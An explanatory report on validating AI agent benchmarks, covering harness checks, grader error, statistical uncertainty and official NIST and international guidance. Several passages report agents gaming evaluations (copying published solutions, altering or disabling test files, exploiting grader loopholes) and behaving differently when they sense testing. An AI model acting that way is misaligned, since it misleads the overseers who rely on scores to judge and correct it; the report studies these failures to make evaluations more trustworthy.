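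An agent that keeps notes between tasks changes during the test. By task 400 it may have learned from 399 attempts, so the score can depend on the order of the tasks. The laboratory could clear the agent's memory before each task, which measures the agent as delivered. It could also keep the memory and repeat the test with the tasks in several orders, which measures how well the agent learns as it works. Either method is reasonable if it matches the context of use.

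Researchers have written relatively little about how these guidelines apply to agents that learn. Mirto and colleagues classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, and found that 105 mainly concerned behaviour while only 14 mainly concerned validity over time. The gap is large, although one person screened the papers and the counts measure the amount of work, not its quality.

**Agents can be optimised against the test.** Training can reward an agent for anything that raises its score, including exploiting a flaw in the test. A physical system, such as flowing coolant, does not adapt to measurement in this way. The International Network lists examples such as searching for the answers online, finding solution files left in the test environment and disabling the checks that a repair should pass. NIST advises evaluators to review transcripts for cheating, close loopholes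 in the tasks and state clearly what is allowed.

Developers can cause a similar problem even when the agent doesn't cheat. If they train 20 versions and announce the one with the highest score, some of its lead will probably be luck. Fresh tasks help with this. NIST has started a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Fresh tasks help less with loopholes, because a grader that accepts a repair with its checks disabled will accept it on new tasks too.

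An agent may also behave differently when its input suggests that it is being tested. The International Network recommends reporting any awareness of being tested that a model expresses, but warns that a model may be aware without expressing it. This weakens validation in a way that doesn't arise with the cooling plate, because a more careful test may be easier for the agent to recognise.

### Can anyone verify an agent's behaviour?

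*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) presents a theorem that no general procedure can decide, for every agent, whether it meets a standard of behaviour. The paper models an agent as a program that alternates between acting and receiving an input. A standard is a set of acceptable histories, where a history is the full sequence of actions and inputs so far. An agent meets the standard if, after any acceptable history, it always chooses an action that leads to another acceptable one.

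The proof relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result. If some programs have a certain kind of input–output behaviour and others don't, no procedure can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. Jilk therefore only has to show that some agents meet the standard and others break it. The stated conditions don't quite guarantee that any program can meet the standard, but assuming that one can is mild, since otherwise there would be nothing to verify.

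No procedure can determine for every agent whether it will always behave acceptably. Suppose an agent repairs software properly, but after each action it also runs one more step of an unrelated program. If that program ever stops, the agent deletes the customer's files. The agent behaves acceptably forever only if the other program runs forever. A procedure that could verify every agent could therefore tell whether any given program will stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

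The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular agent behaves well. An agent that never acts, for example, is easy to verify. Jilk objects that such proofs are impractical, because developers would need a new one after every change to the agent's code, and a proof for a learning agent would have to cover every history from which it might learn.

Jilk also considers a separate program that checks each proposed action and replaces any that breaks the rules. Developers could verify this checker once and keep using it while the agent learns, but they would have to update the rules when the agent's inputs or means of acting changed, and stop the agent from tampering with the checker. Even then, obeying the rules would not guarantee good outcomes, because choosing the right rules requires a model of the physical world and of how people will react, and no such model is complete.

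The argument is sound, but it concerns a stronger kind of verification than VVUQ requires. The laboratory has to verify that its harness scored 500 finished attempts correctly, which doesn't require predicting everything the agent might do. Validation doesn't require certainty either. Jakeman and colleagues say it determines whether a model is acceptable for a specific purpose, "rather than universally correct". *VITAL* (2026), a framework for agents in drug development and clinical trials, similarly requires acceptable behaviour within a specified context of use. Jilk limits the conclusion to certainty about general AI and accepts that some of the methods may be useful in narrow domains.

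This reply is strongest when the stated use is narrow. An evaluator can sample tasks from "repairs to Python web applications, with a programmer reviewing every change", but not from "anything a customer asks for", even if that is called a context of use.

Rare, severe failures are also difficult to detect by testing. If an agent deleted a customer's files once in every 1,000 tasks, a test of 500 independent tasks would have about a 61% chance of revealing no deletions. A test large enough to estimate the repair rate could therefore be too small for deciding whether the agent can work unsupervised. A checker that blocks deletions may help more with that decision than a larger test.

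### What official guidance asks for

Guidance specific to AI evaluation is recent, and much of it is still in draft. NIST has observed that many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid".

NIST published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) in January 2026. The draft is voluntary and covers both language models and agents, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Comments closed on 31 March. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, and the International Network's guidance in July still linked to the draft.

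Much of the draft's guidance is close to VVUQ. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that evaluators should document the intended use of a result and the ability they want to measure, and say whether the test measures that ability directly or by proxy. They should also quantify uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond the test's scope. According to the draft, automated tests are most suitable for structured tasks with stable, checkable answers, and less suitable for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people.

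*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of Princeton researchers, argues that the draft should ask for more evidence about reliability. The draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the comment recommends making repeated attempts a basic requirement. Suppose two agents each average 34% on 500 tasks. One always solves the same 170 tasks, while the other has a 34% chance of solving each task. They could get the same score on a single run, but a customer could learn which tasks to give the first agent and would have to check all of the second agent's work.

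The Princeton group ran each task five times and varied the wording of instructions, the format of data and faults in the tools. Across 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The group describes these findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of tests, and newer models may differ. Still, the findings are a good reason to measure reliability separately instead of assuming it rises with accuracy.

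NIST's August 2026 draft on the TEVV-Athlon framework (AI 200-2) takes a broader approach. It describes a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own objectives, choosing test events and tools that produce data on the concepts they want to measure. The framework explicitly includes agents and aims to assess real-world impact, so it is closer to validation than a benchmark score alone. Comments closed on 6 October. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a further draft in November, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift studies measure how much AI improves people's ability to do a task.

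The International Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its July document was its first on best practice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that the document builds on AI 800-2. The document is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. They should justify why a test measures the intended ability, keep full logs, record the model version and settings, and report uncertainty. The glossary also describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators agree on their methods and objectives before collecting data, which resembles NASA's requirement for acceptance criteria.

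The document does not cover agentic evaluations. The International Network accepts that many of its practices apply to agents, but considers that agents raise further questions about reliability, scaffolds and the isolated environments they run in. The document refers readers to AI 800-2 and other work for those questions. It also does not cover how to interpret results, the step at which a laboratory would have to argue from a score to a claim about deployment. AISI expects the network's next set of best practices to emphasize agents.

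These documents mainly help people evaluate a model or agent that already exists. The invented laboratory could follow them carefully and still not know whether its new training method was generally better.

The European Union has gone further than voluntary advice on measurement by including scientific standards in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network, the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is right for the test conditions and does not come from a fault in the method, so it is the closest of the three to verification. External validity means that the result also holds under real-world conditions, so it corresponds to validation. A developer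 would need to report more than a benchmark score to demonstrate either kind of validity.

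## How is the test itself checked for errors?

The invented laboratory's gain of 15 tasks out of 500 could come from a few faulty tasks or a slightly lenient grader, so the laboratory should verify its test harness before it interprets the scores. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) provides a specification for this verification, in which a task is valid if its grader passes any solution that does what the instruction asks and rejects all others.

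Since nobody can try every solution, engineers can check a test by submitting a few solutions whose correct grade they already know. They check simulation code in the same way, by running it on problems with known answers. Dan and colleagues used such checks to revise SWE-Bench Pro, a public test of software-repair agents, and repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks.

### Checks on the harness

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
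|---|---|---|
| Submit a known correct solution | Missing software, wrong test files, time limits that are too short | Tests that accept only that solution |
| Have someone solve the task from the instruction alone | Requirements that the tests enforce but the instruction omits | Other correct solutions that would fail |
| Submit nothing | A grader that rewards the starting state | A grader that accepts wrong work |
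| Submit solutions known to be wrong | Tests that are too weak | Mistakes that nobody thought to try |
| Reset the environment and compare it with the original | Files or records left over from an earlier attempt | Changes elsewhere, such as to a live website |
| Look for answers within the agent's reach | Solutions or tests that the agent can read or alter | Solutions that the model learned in training |

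The known correct solution to a software task is usually the repair that the project's own programmers made, and it can pass the test even when the task is unfair. One SWE-Bench Pro task asked for a list of the applications on a Mac. Two agent setups followed the instruction and reported an application as "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample" because the programmers' repair happened to remove the ending. No agent had solved the original version. Once the instruction mentioned the ending, all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried solved it. Dan and colleagues also had a second engineer, who had not seen the programmers' repair, solve each revised task from its instruction alone.

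An agent that does nothing should fail every task, but *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a well-known test of customer-service agents. In those tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader passed any agent that left the database unchanged. An agent built on GPT-4o scored only 35% on the airline tasks. A better grader would also check that the agent had told the customer why the change was impossible.

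Checking that the tests reject wrong solutions is harder because there are so many of them. In another SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent had to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests covered only what happened when something went wrong, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed. Evaluators can look for such gaps by introducing plausible mistakes into a correct solution and seeing whether the tests catch them. The test inputs also need enough variety. KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its inputs but not their shape or layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that it overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

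Resetting the environment matters because a booking left over from one attempt could let the agent pass the next without doing any work. But a reset can't restore a website that someone else runs. In OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, 13 of the 46 tasks using the Chrome browser had stopped working because websites had changed. According to Zhu and colleagues, this lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

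The agent's changes can interfere with grading too. The original SWE-Bench Pro harness graded repairs in the workspace the agent had used. In 44 runs, it could not install its tests because the agent had edited the same file. Other agents passed only because they had altered files outside the repair. The revised harness restores the test files and grades each repair in a fresh copy of the environment.

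Agents can score much higher when they have access to the answers. While revising the test, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions in 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked access to the website that hosts the code, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. SWE-Lancer, another software test, let agents alter its test files, so an agent could score 100% without solving anything. Blocking the network and protecting the test files would fix these problems, but a model may still remember a solution from its training data.

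Some of this work is slow. Dan and colleagues' engineers spent 404 hours on 200 suspect tasks, or about two hours each. Submitting nothing and submitting the known solution are quick checks that a laboratory can automate for all 500 tasks. Tasks that pass every check may still not resemble customers' repairs.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues compiled checks like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew on 17 agent tests that leading AI developers used or that had won academic awards, along with known faults, software-testing practice and their own experience building tests.

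The checklist has three parts. The first is task validity, which means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second is outcome validity, which means that a passing grade shows the agent did the task. The third is reporting, including whether the developers publish the harness, acknowledge its faults and give the statistical uncertainty.

The team applied the checklist to ten open-source tests, giving one point for each item a test satisfied. Where they suspected a fault, they ran experiments to measure its effect. Seven tests had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

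The errors in agents' measured performance reached 100% in relative terms. This can happen on SWE-Lancer because an agent that solved nothing could still receive a score, all of which would be an error. That figure describes what the fault made possible, not what a typical agent gained from it. The 38% on τ-bench likewise came from an agent built to do nothing, and an agent that tried to help customers would probably have gained less. The KernelBench estimate is more informative about ordinary scores because it came from re-examining programs that an AI system had already produced.

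The team also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a command in the database log without checking that the command had run, which overstated success by 32.5 percentage points. The team also noticed that agents always passed one kind of attack, and found that the agents could reach a server directly when they were supposed to go through the website. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10 points. Together, the corrections reduced the overestimation by 33 percentage points, so the two effects probably overlap. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. It is good evidence that the checklist can find large errors, but it comes from a single test with an unusually complicated grader.

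### What became of SWE-bench Verified?

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench contained many unfair tasks. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 problems were kept. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), this review checked whether the tests rejected valid repairs but not whether they accepted bad ones.

Studies have found that the tests used to grade coding agents often pass wrong repairs. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three agents in which an average of 7.8% of the passing repairs were wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate. They wrote new tests for code that the old ones did not cover, and generated plausible but wrong repairs to find further gaps. They then retested 11,041 repairs that had passed, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents, and 2,184 (19.78%) failed. The top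 agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

Stricter tests can also reject good repairs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found that 53 had new tests tied to details of the reference solution. They revised or removed those tests, but the 19.78% figure still depends on the remaining tests being fair. The change in ranking suggests that weak tests had helped some agents more than others, which matters most to anyone comparing two agents.

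OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) returns to the problem of valid repairs that fail the tests. It describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Most were tests that required a particular implementation or checked for features the instruction never mentioned. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the instruction. The 59.4% doesn't apply to all of SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed. However, about 82 of the audited tasks were faulty, which is at least 16% of the full set of 500.

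OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem for some tasks, which means the models had seen those tasks in training. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. That is about twice the invented laboratory's gain of 15, so a difference in training data between two agents could easily account for the whole gain.

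In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice in July, after an audit of the test. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, reports a separate audit that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

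Dan and colleagues published their revised version in October. The best agent solves 99.4% of the revised version's 642 tasks, so the test barely separates the strongest agents, though it still distinguishes weaker ones. The research organisation Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* but still runs the 484 tasks that it has validated on its own computers.

Faulty tests do further damage when developers use them to train agents, because the tests penalise the agents for correct work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set for software agents. Two AI systems looked for faults, and a suspected fault counted only if running the code reproduced it. At least one system flagged the tests in 1,091 tasks for rejecting a valid repair, and both flagged 963 of these.

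### Checking the final state of a database

Many agents do office work that has no software tests. Their graders may rely on the agent's final message, screenshots or the records the agent leaves behind.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an agent that reports adding a customer's request for a quiet room to a hotel booking when the field for special requests is still empty. To catch such cases, ThinkingBox gives the agent a fresh set of business records for each attempt and compares the final database with the expected one. The agent can take any route to the right result, but a missing, wrong or extra change makes it fail. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) report in *One Success Isn't Reliability* that reviewers confirmed that each of the 507 tasks had a clear solution and reset properly, and that its grader rejected both inaction and incorrect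 changes.

Li and colleagues also tested how often a grader would be wrong if it relied on simpler signs of success. They analysed 121,680 attempts by 12 models, of which 79,853 had failed the database check. In 64,586 of those failures (80.88%), the agent had used a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation cleanly, so a grader that accepted those two signs would have wrongly passed them. These false passes make up 53% of all attempts, while the actual success rate was 34%. The signs were deliberately crude, and the comparison assumes the database check is correct, so it can't reveal errors in that check.

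Screenshots provide more evidence than the agent's message, but a model can misread them or overlook the important one. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a vision-language model, which judges from images and text, passed 15.4% of failed attempts on phone apps, 27.9% on desktop tasks and 24.8% on scientific software. VeriCUA's own verifier, which inspects the application before judging, passed 7.7%, 13.9% and 5.4%. Its rates were lower partly because it gave no verdict in 18–30% of cases, and these cases were counted as failures. On scientific software, it recognised only 60% of real successes, the same as the vision-language model.

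Database checks also have limits. The do-nothing agent passed τ-bench's airline tasks because the grader checked for an unchanged database. In 477 of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, the grader ignores the final message, so an agent can make the right change, give the customer false information about it and still pass. In the other 30 tasks, an AI model also answers a narrow question, such as whether the agent said that the room preference was not guaranteed. ThinkingBox leaves out tasks with several defensible outcomes because it accepts only one final state for each task.

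### Validating a model used as a grader

When a model does the grading, evaluators need to know how often it is wrong. The International Network recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

Suppose the laboratory takes 200 finished attempts and has two people grade each one without knowing which agent produced it or how the model graded it. After settling their disagreements, they count 60 successes and 140 failures. The model passes 54 of the successes and 14 of the failures, so it agrees with the people on 180 attempts, or 90%. But a grader that failed everything would agree with them 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

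κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side passes an attempt. The people pass 30% and the model passes 34%, so

p_e = 0.30 × 0.34 + 0.70 × 0.66 = 0.564

κ = (0.90 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564) ≈ 0.77

A grader that failed everything would get a kappa of 0, and a perfect one would get 1. People don't agree perfectly with each other, so the laboratory should also calculate kappa between its two human graders, using their grades from before they settled their disagreements. If that is also about 0.77, the model agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that their own grader of web tasks met this standard.

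Kappa doesn't distinguish wrong passes from wrong fails, so the laboratory should also report that the grader passed 10% of failures (14 of 140) and failed 10% of successes (6 of 60). If the laboratory adjusts the grader's instructions after seeing these results, it needs a new sample to measure any improvement.

A grader that agrees with people on one set of attempts may not do so on another. On 300 tasks, a grader called WebVoyager had a kappa of 0.70 with human judgements, which matched the agreement between people. When Rosset and colleagues tried a version of it on their own collection of attempts, it wrongly passed at least 45% of failures. They also used a different underlying model, so either the model or the attempts could explain the gap. A laboratory should therefore repeat the validation whenever it changes the grader or the kind of agent being graded.

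A test's answer key can also contain errors. The Princeton group's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* found errors in τ-bench's answer key that made agents look overconfident, because an agent could be confident and right but still be marked wrong. When the group used only tasks without known errors, almost every agent appeared better at predicting its own success.

### How grader errors change a score

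Let p be an agent's true success rate, a the share of failures that the grader wrongly passes and b the share of successes that it wrongly fails. On average, the reported score is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose the new method made no difference and the laboratory's new agent truly solves 31% of the tasks, like the old one. If the grader wrongly passes 5% of its failures and wrongly fails 2% of its successes, the score becomes

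0.31 × 0.98 + 0.69 × 0.05 ≈ 0.338

The grader wrongly fails about 3 of the agent's 155 real successes and wrongly passes about 17 of its 345 failures. The agent therefore appears to solve 169 tasks, close to the 170 that the laboratory announced. False passes outnumber false failures because the agent fails more than twice as often as it succeeds. If its true success rate were above about 71%, the same grader would make the agent look worse than it is.

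This creates a false gain only if the errors affect the new agent more than the old one. If the grader's error rates were the same for both agents, both would score about 33.8%, and a real gain of three points would shrink to 2.8. But the errors could easily be uneven. For example, if the laboratory used the same grader to train only the new agent, that agent could have learned to produce work that the grader wrongly accepts. The laboratory should therefore measure the error rates separately for each agent.

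If it knows those rates, it can correct the score:

p = (reported score − a) / (1 − a − b) = (0.34 − 0.05) / 0.93 ≈ 0.312

The correction depends on accurate error rates. If a could be from 3% to 7%, the corrected score could be from 32.6% down to 29.7%, a range as wide as the announced gain. To measure a 5% error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, people would have to grade about 1,800 failures, but the laboratory has only about 675 from both agents combined. Here it would be easier to have people review all 325 attempts that the grader passed, which would reveal the false passes directly.

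## How uncertain is an agent's score?

Even with a perfect grader, the invented laboratory's scores would vary from run to run. Its agents solved 170 and 155 of the 500 tasks, but another pair of runs might have given 163 and 160. To quantify the uncertainty, the laboratory has to work out whether chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of 15 tasks. In research on agents, "uncertainty quantification" can also mean estimating how likely an agent is to fail at its current task, as in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026).

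### Sources of variation

Six things could have changed the laboratory's scores, and their importance depends on which claim it wants to make.

| Source | "The agent averages 34% on these tasks" | "It would score about 34% on tasks of this kind" | "The training method is better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated test runs | Matters | Matters | Matters |
| Grader | Matters if its verdicts vary | Matters if its verdicts vary | Matters if its verdicts vary |
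| Choice of tasks | No effect | Matters | Matters, unless the claim covers only these tasks |
| Settings | Held fixed | Matter if customers use other settings | Matter if the gain depends on them |
| Training seed | No effect | No effect | Matters |
| Training data | No effect | No effect | Matters |

The training seed and data matter only for the claim about the method, because the other two claims are about an agent that is already trained. A different laboratory would add further variation.

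Settings can have a large effect on an agent's score. Temperature, for example, controls how randomly a model chooses each token, a small piece of text. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, with the same scaffold, averaged 31.4% at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. Because the laboratory chooses the temperature, it should report the setting and not treat the difference as random error.

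An AI judge can give the same work different marks. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use images and tools, measures this variation separately from variation in the agents. When the judge graded the same finished attempts three times, the scores of two agents had standard deviations (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Three complete reruns for two models gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. The judge may therefore contribute about as much variation as the agent, although three repeats give only a rough estimate.

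The combined effect can be much larger. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 23 runs of one agent setup on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, which also uses an AI judge, scored between 57.9% and 76.8%.

### Lessons from reinforcement learning

Researchers encountered lucky training runs earlier in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding successful behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed enough that a statistical test indicated different distributions (p = 0.0016). This single split shows that an average of five runs can mislead, but it does not show how often that happens.

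The score also depended on the software implementation. With the same network size, three implementations of this algorithm averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on the running task. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues measured the problem on a larger scale by training five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games. Most published results on these games came from three or five training runs. Median scores from small groups of their runs varied so much that the published order of two algorithms was probably wrong. They estimated that a reasonably precise median needed 50–100 runs, more than most projects could run.

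They therefore recommended that researchers with few training runs at least report an interval instead of a single number. They also preferred the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. It needs fewer training runs than the median, and extreme scores on a few games can't dominate it.

Repeated training is harder with agents based on large language models, because each training run can cost so much. Researchers can more easily rerun a finished agent, and have done so in several recent tests. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran a single coding task 52 times for each pairing it studied. Repeated test runs address only part of the older problem, because they don't capture differences between training runs.

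### Running the same agent again

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models with two scaffolds at two temperatures on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. One agent's score ranged from 28.8% to 32.4% with no change to the agent or the test. That 3.6-point gap is wider than the one the laboratory announced.

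The standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The variation remained at temperature 0, even though the model then always picks the most likely token and every run should be identical. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, which can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

A small difference can then grow. In two runs at temperature 0, the model Qwen3-32B was asked to add a feature to Django, a tool for building websites. Its output was identical for 93 tokens, then it wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

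*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs faster, ran eight agents three times each and found standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points in their scores. The best agent scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, but it came first in every run. The same agents also came second and last each time, so a few runs can be enough to rank agents whose scores are far apart.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) reports a much steadier agent. Astra, which operated a computer at a low-effort setting, fully solved 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs and six in none, so its success varied on only two. By contrast, *AgentLens* (2026) tested a mid-range coding agent five times and got mixed results on 16 of 32 test points. A laboratory therefore can't safely use the standard deviation of someone else's agent and has to measure its own agent's.

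### One success in five, or five in five?

An average score doesn't show whether an agent solves the same tasks every time. Two other measures do, and evaluators can calculate both from repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an evaluator runs N tasks m times each, and the agent solves task i in cᵢ of those runs, then

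pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ [C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose an agent solves a task in three of ten runs. There are 45 ways to pick two of those runs. In 21 of them both runs failed, and in three both succeeded. The task therefore contributes 1 − 21/45, or about 53%, to pass@2, and 3/45, or about 7%, to pass^2.

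For DeepSWE-preview with the scaffold its developers had used in training, Bjarnason and colleagues found a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the agent had always solved the same tasks, all three figures would have been 34.4%. If every task had been equally difficult, with a 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The agent was between these extremes. It nearly always solved some tasks, never solved others, and had varying results from run to run on many.

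The better measure depends on the context of use. Pass@5 is relevant if a programmer or a reliable test can pick out the one good repair from five attempts. Pass^5 is more relevant if the agent works unsupervised and customers expect it to succeed every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also measures consistency separately from accuracy. It scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of attempts that succeeded, and averages the scores. A task the agent always completes or always fails scores 1, and one it completes half the time scores 0.

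### From these tasks to similar ones

The laboratory's agent either solves a task or doesn't, so each result is 1 or 0. If the agent solves a fraction p of n independently chosen tasks, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.34 × 0.66/500) ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 points. The standard error is the standard deviation that the score would have if the laboratory could repeat the whole exercise with new tasks. About 95% of such scores would fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the laboratory can report 34% ± 4.2 points for tasks of this kind.

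That figure already includes the variation between runs, because each result depends both on which task the laboratory happened to choose and on how that attempt went. The total variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is the sum of the two parts:

p(1 − p) = (variance between tasks) + (average variance within a task)

Suppose the agent's score on the fixed 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If its luck is independent across tasks, the variance within a task is 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.112. The total variance is 0.34 × 0.66 ≈ 0.224, so about half comes from luck and half from differences between tasks. Running the agent many more times would remove the half due to luck and reduce the standard error from 2.1 to about 1.5 points, but only more tasks could reduce it further.

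The uncertainty in an agent's score depends on whether the evaluator is measuring benchmark accuracy (performance on the tasks in the test) or generalised accuracy (performance on similar tasks). One run gives the laboratory a benchmark accuracy of 34% ± 2.9 points, which reflects only the variation between runs, and a generalised accuracy of 34% ± 4.2 points. The usual formula gives the wider interval, and NIST warns that this overstates the uncertainty when an evaluator cares only about benchmark accuracy.

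Keller and colleagues also propose generalised linear mixed models, which other sciences use widely but AI evaluators seldom do. In a simple version, the chance p that an agent solves a task follows

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + d

where a is the agent's ability and d is how easy the task is. The model is "mixed" because it estimates a separate fixed value for each agent's ability but treats the values of d as random draws from a wider population, usually one that follows a bell curve. By analysing all the agents and tasks together, it can estimate which tasks are difficult and how much they vary.

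On three question-answering tests, this approach gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from the simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. It also showed differences between tests with similar average scores. Models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the penguin problems, they were more consistent when asked the same question again, but their success varied more from one question to another.

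The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, which may not hold for agents. For example, if faulty graders make 50 tasks in a software test impossible, a bell curve may poorly describe the difficulty of its tasks. NIST notes that the models provide some ways to check such assumptions, and unusual difficulty estimates can help find faulty questions.

### Comparing the two agents

To estimate the uncertainty of the gain, the laboratory could treat the two scores as unrelated. Their standard errors are 2.07 and 2.12 points, and

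SE of the difference = √(2.07² + 2.12²) ≈ 2.96 points

The gain is then 3 ± 5.8 points, so the new agent could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 points worse to 8.8 points better on tasks of this kind.

This wastes information, because both agents attempted the same 500 tasks. If the test happened to include many difficult tasks, both scores suffered, and the difference between them changed much less. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at the difference on each task. Suppose the results were:

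| | New agent solved it | New agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Old agent solved it** | 100 | 55 |
| **Old agent failed** | 70 | 275 |

The agents did equally well on 375 tasks, so the gain depends on the 125 tasks where only one succeeded. The new agent won 70 of these and the old agent 55. The standard error of the difference is

√(70 + 55 − 15²/500)/500 ≈ 0.022

and the gain becomes 3 ± 4.4 points. That is more precise, at no extra cost, but the interval still includes zero. A sign test asks the same question in a simpler way: if each of the 125 tasks were a coin toss, how often would one side win by at least 15? The answer is about 21% of the time.

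*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparison wherever possible, because models tend to agree on which questions are difficult. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one score. This rule of thumb gives 2.1 points for the laboratory, close to the 2.2 above. A reader who has only the two published scores can use it to judge whether a gain is likely to be more than noise.

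Pairing can't remove the luck in each attempt. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, even two runs of the same agent would have different results on about 112 tasks, and their scores would differ by three points or more about one time in six. The new agent's 15-task lead would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the two agents' results differed on fewer than about 58 tasks. The laboratory was therefore very unlikely to get a convincing three-point gain from one run of each agent, even if the new agent was better.

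### When results are not independent

All these formulas assume that each result adds new information. An evaluator who counts related results as independent will report an interval that is too narrow.

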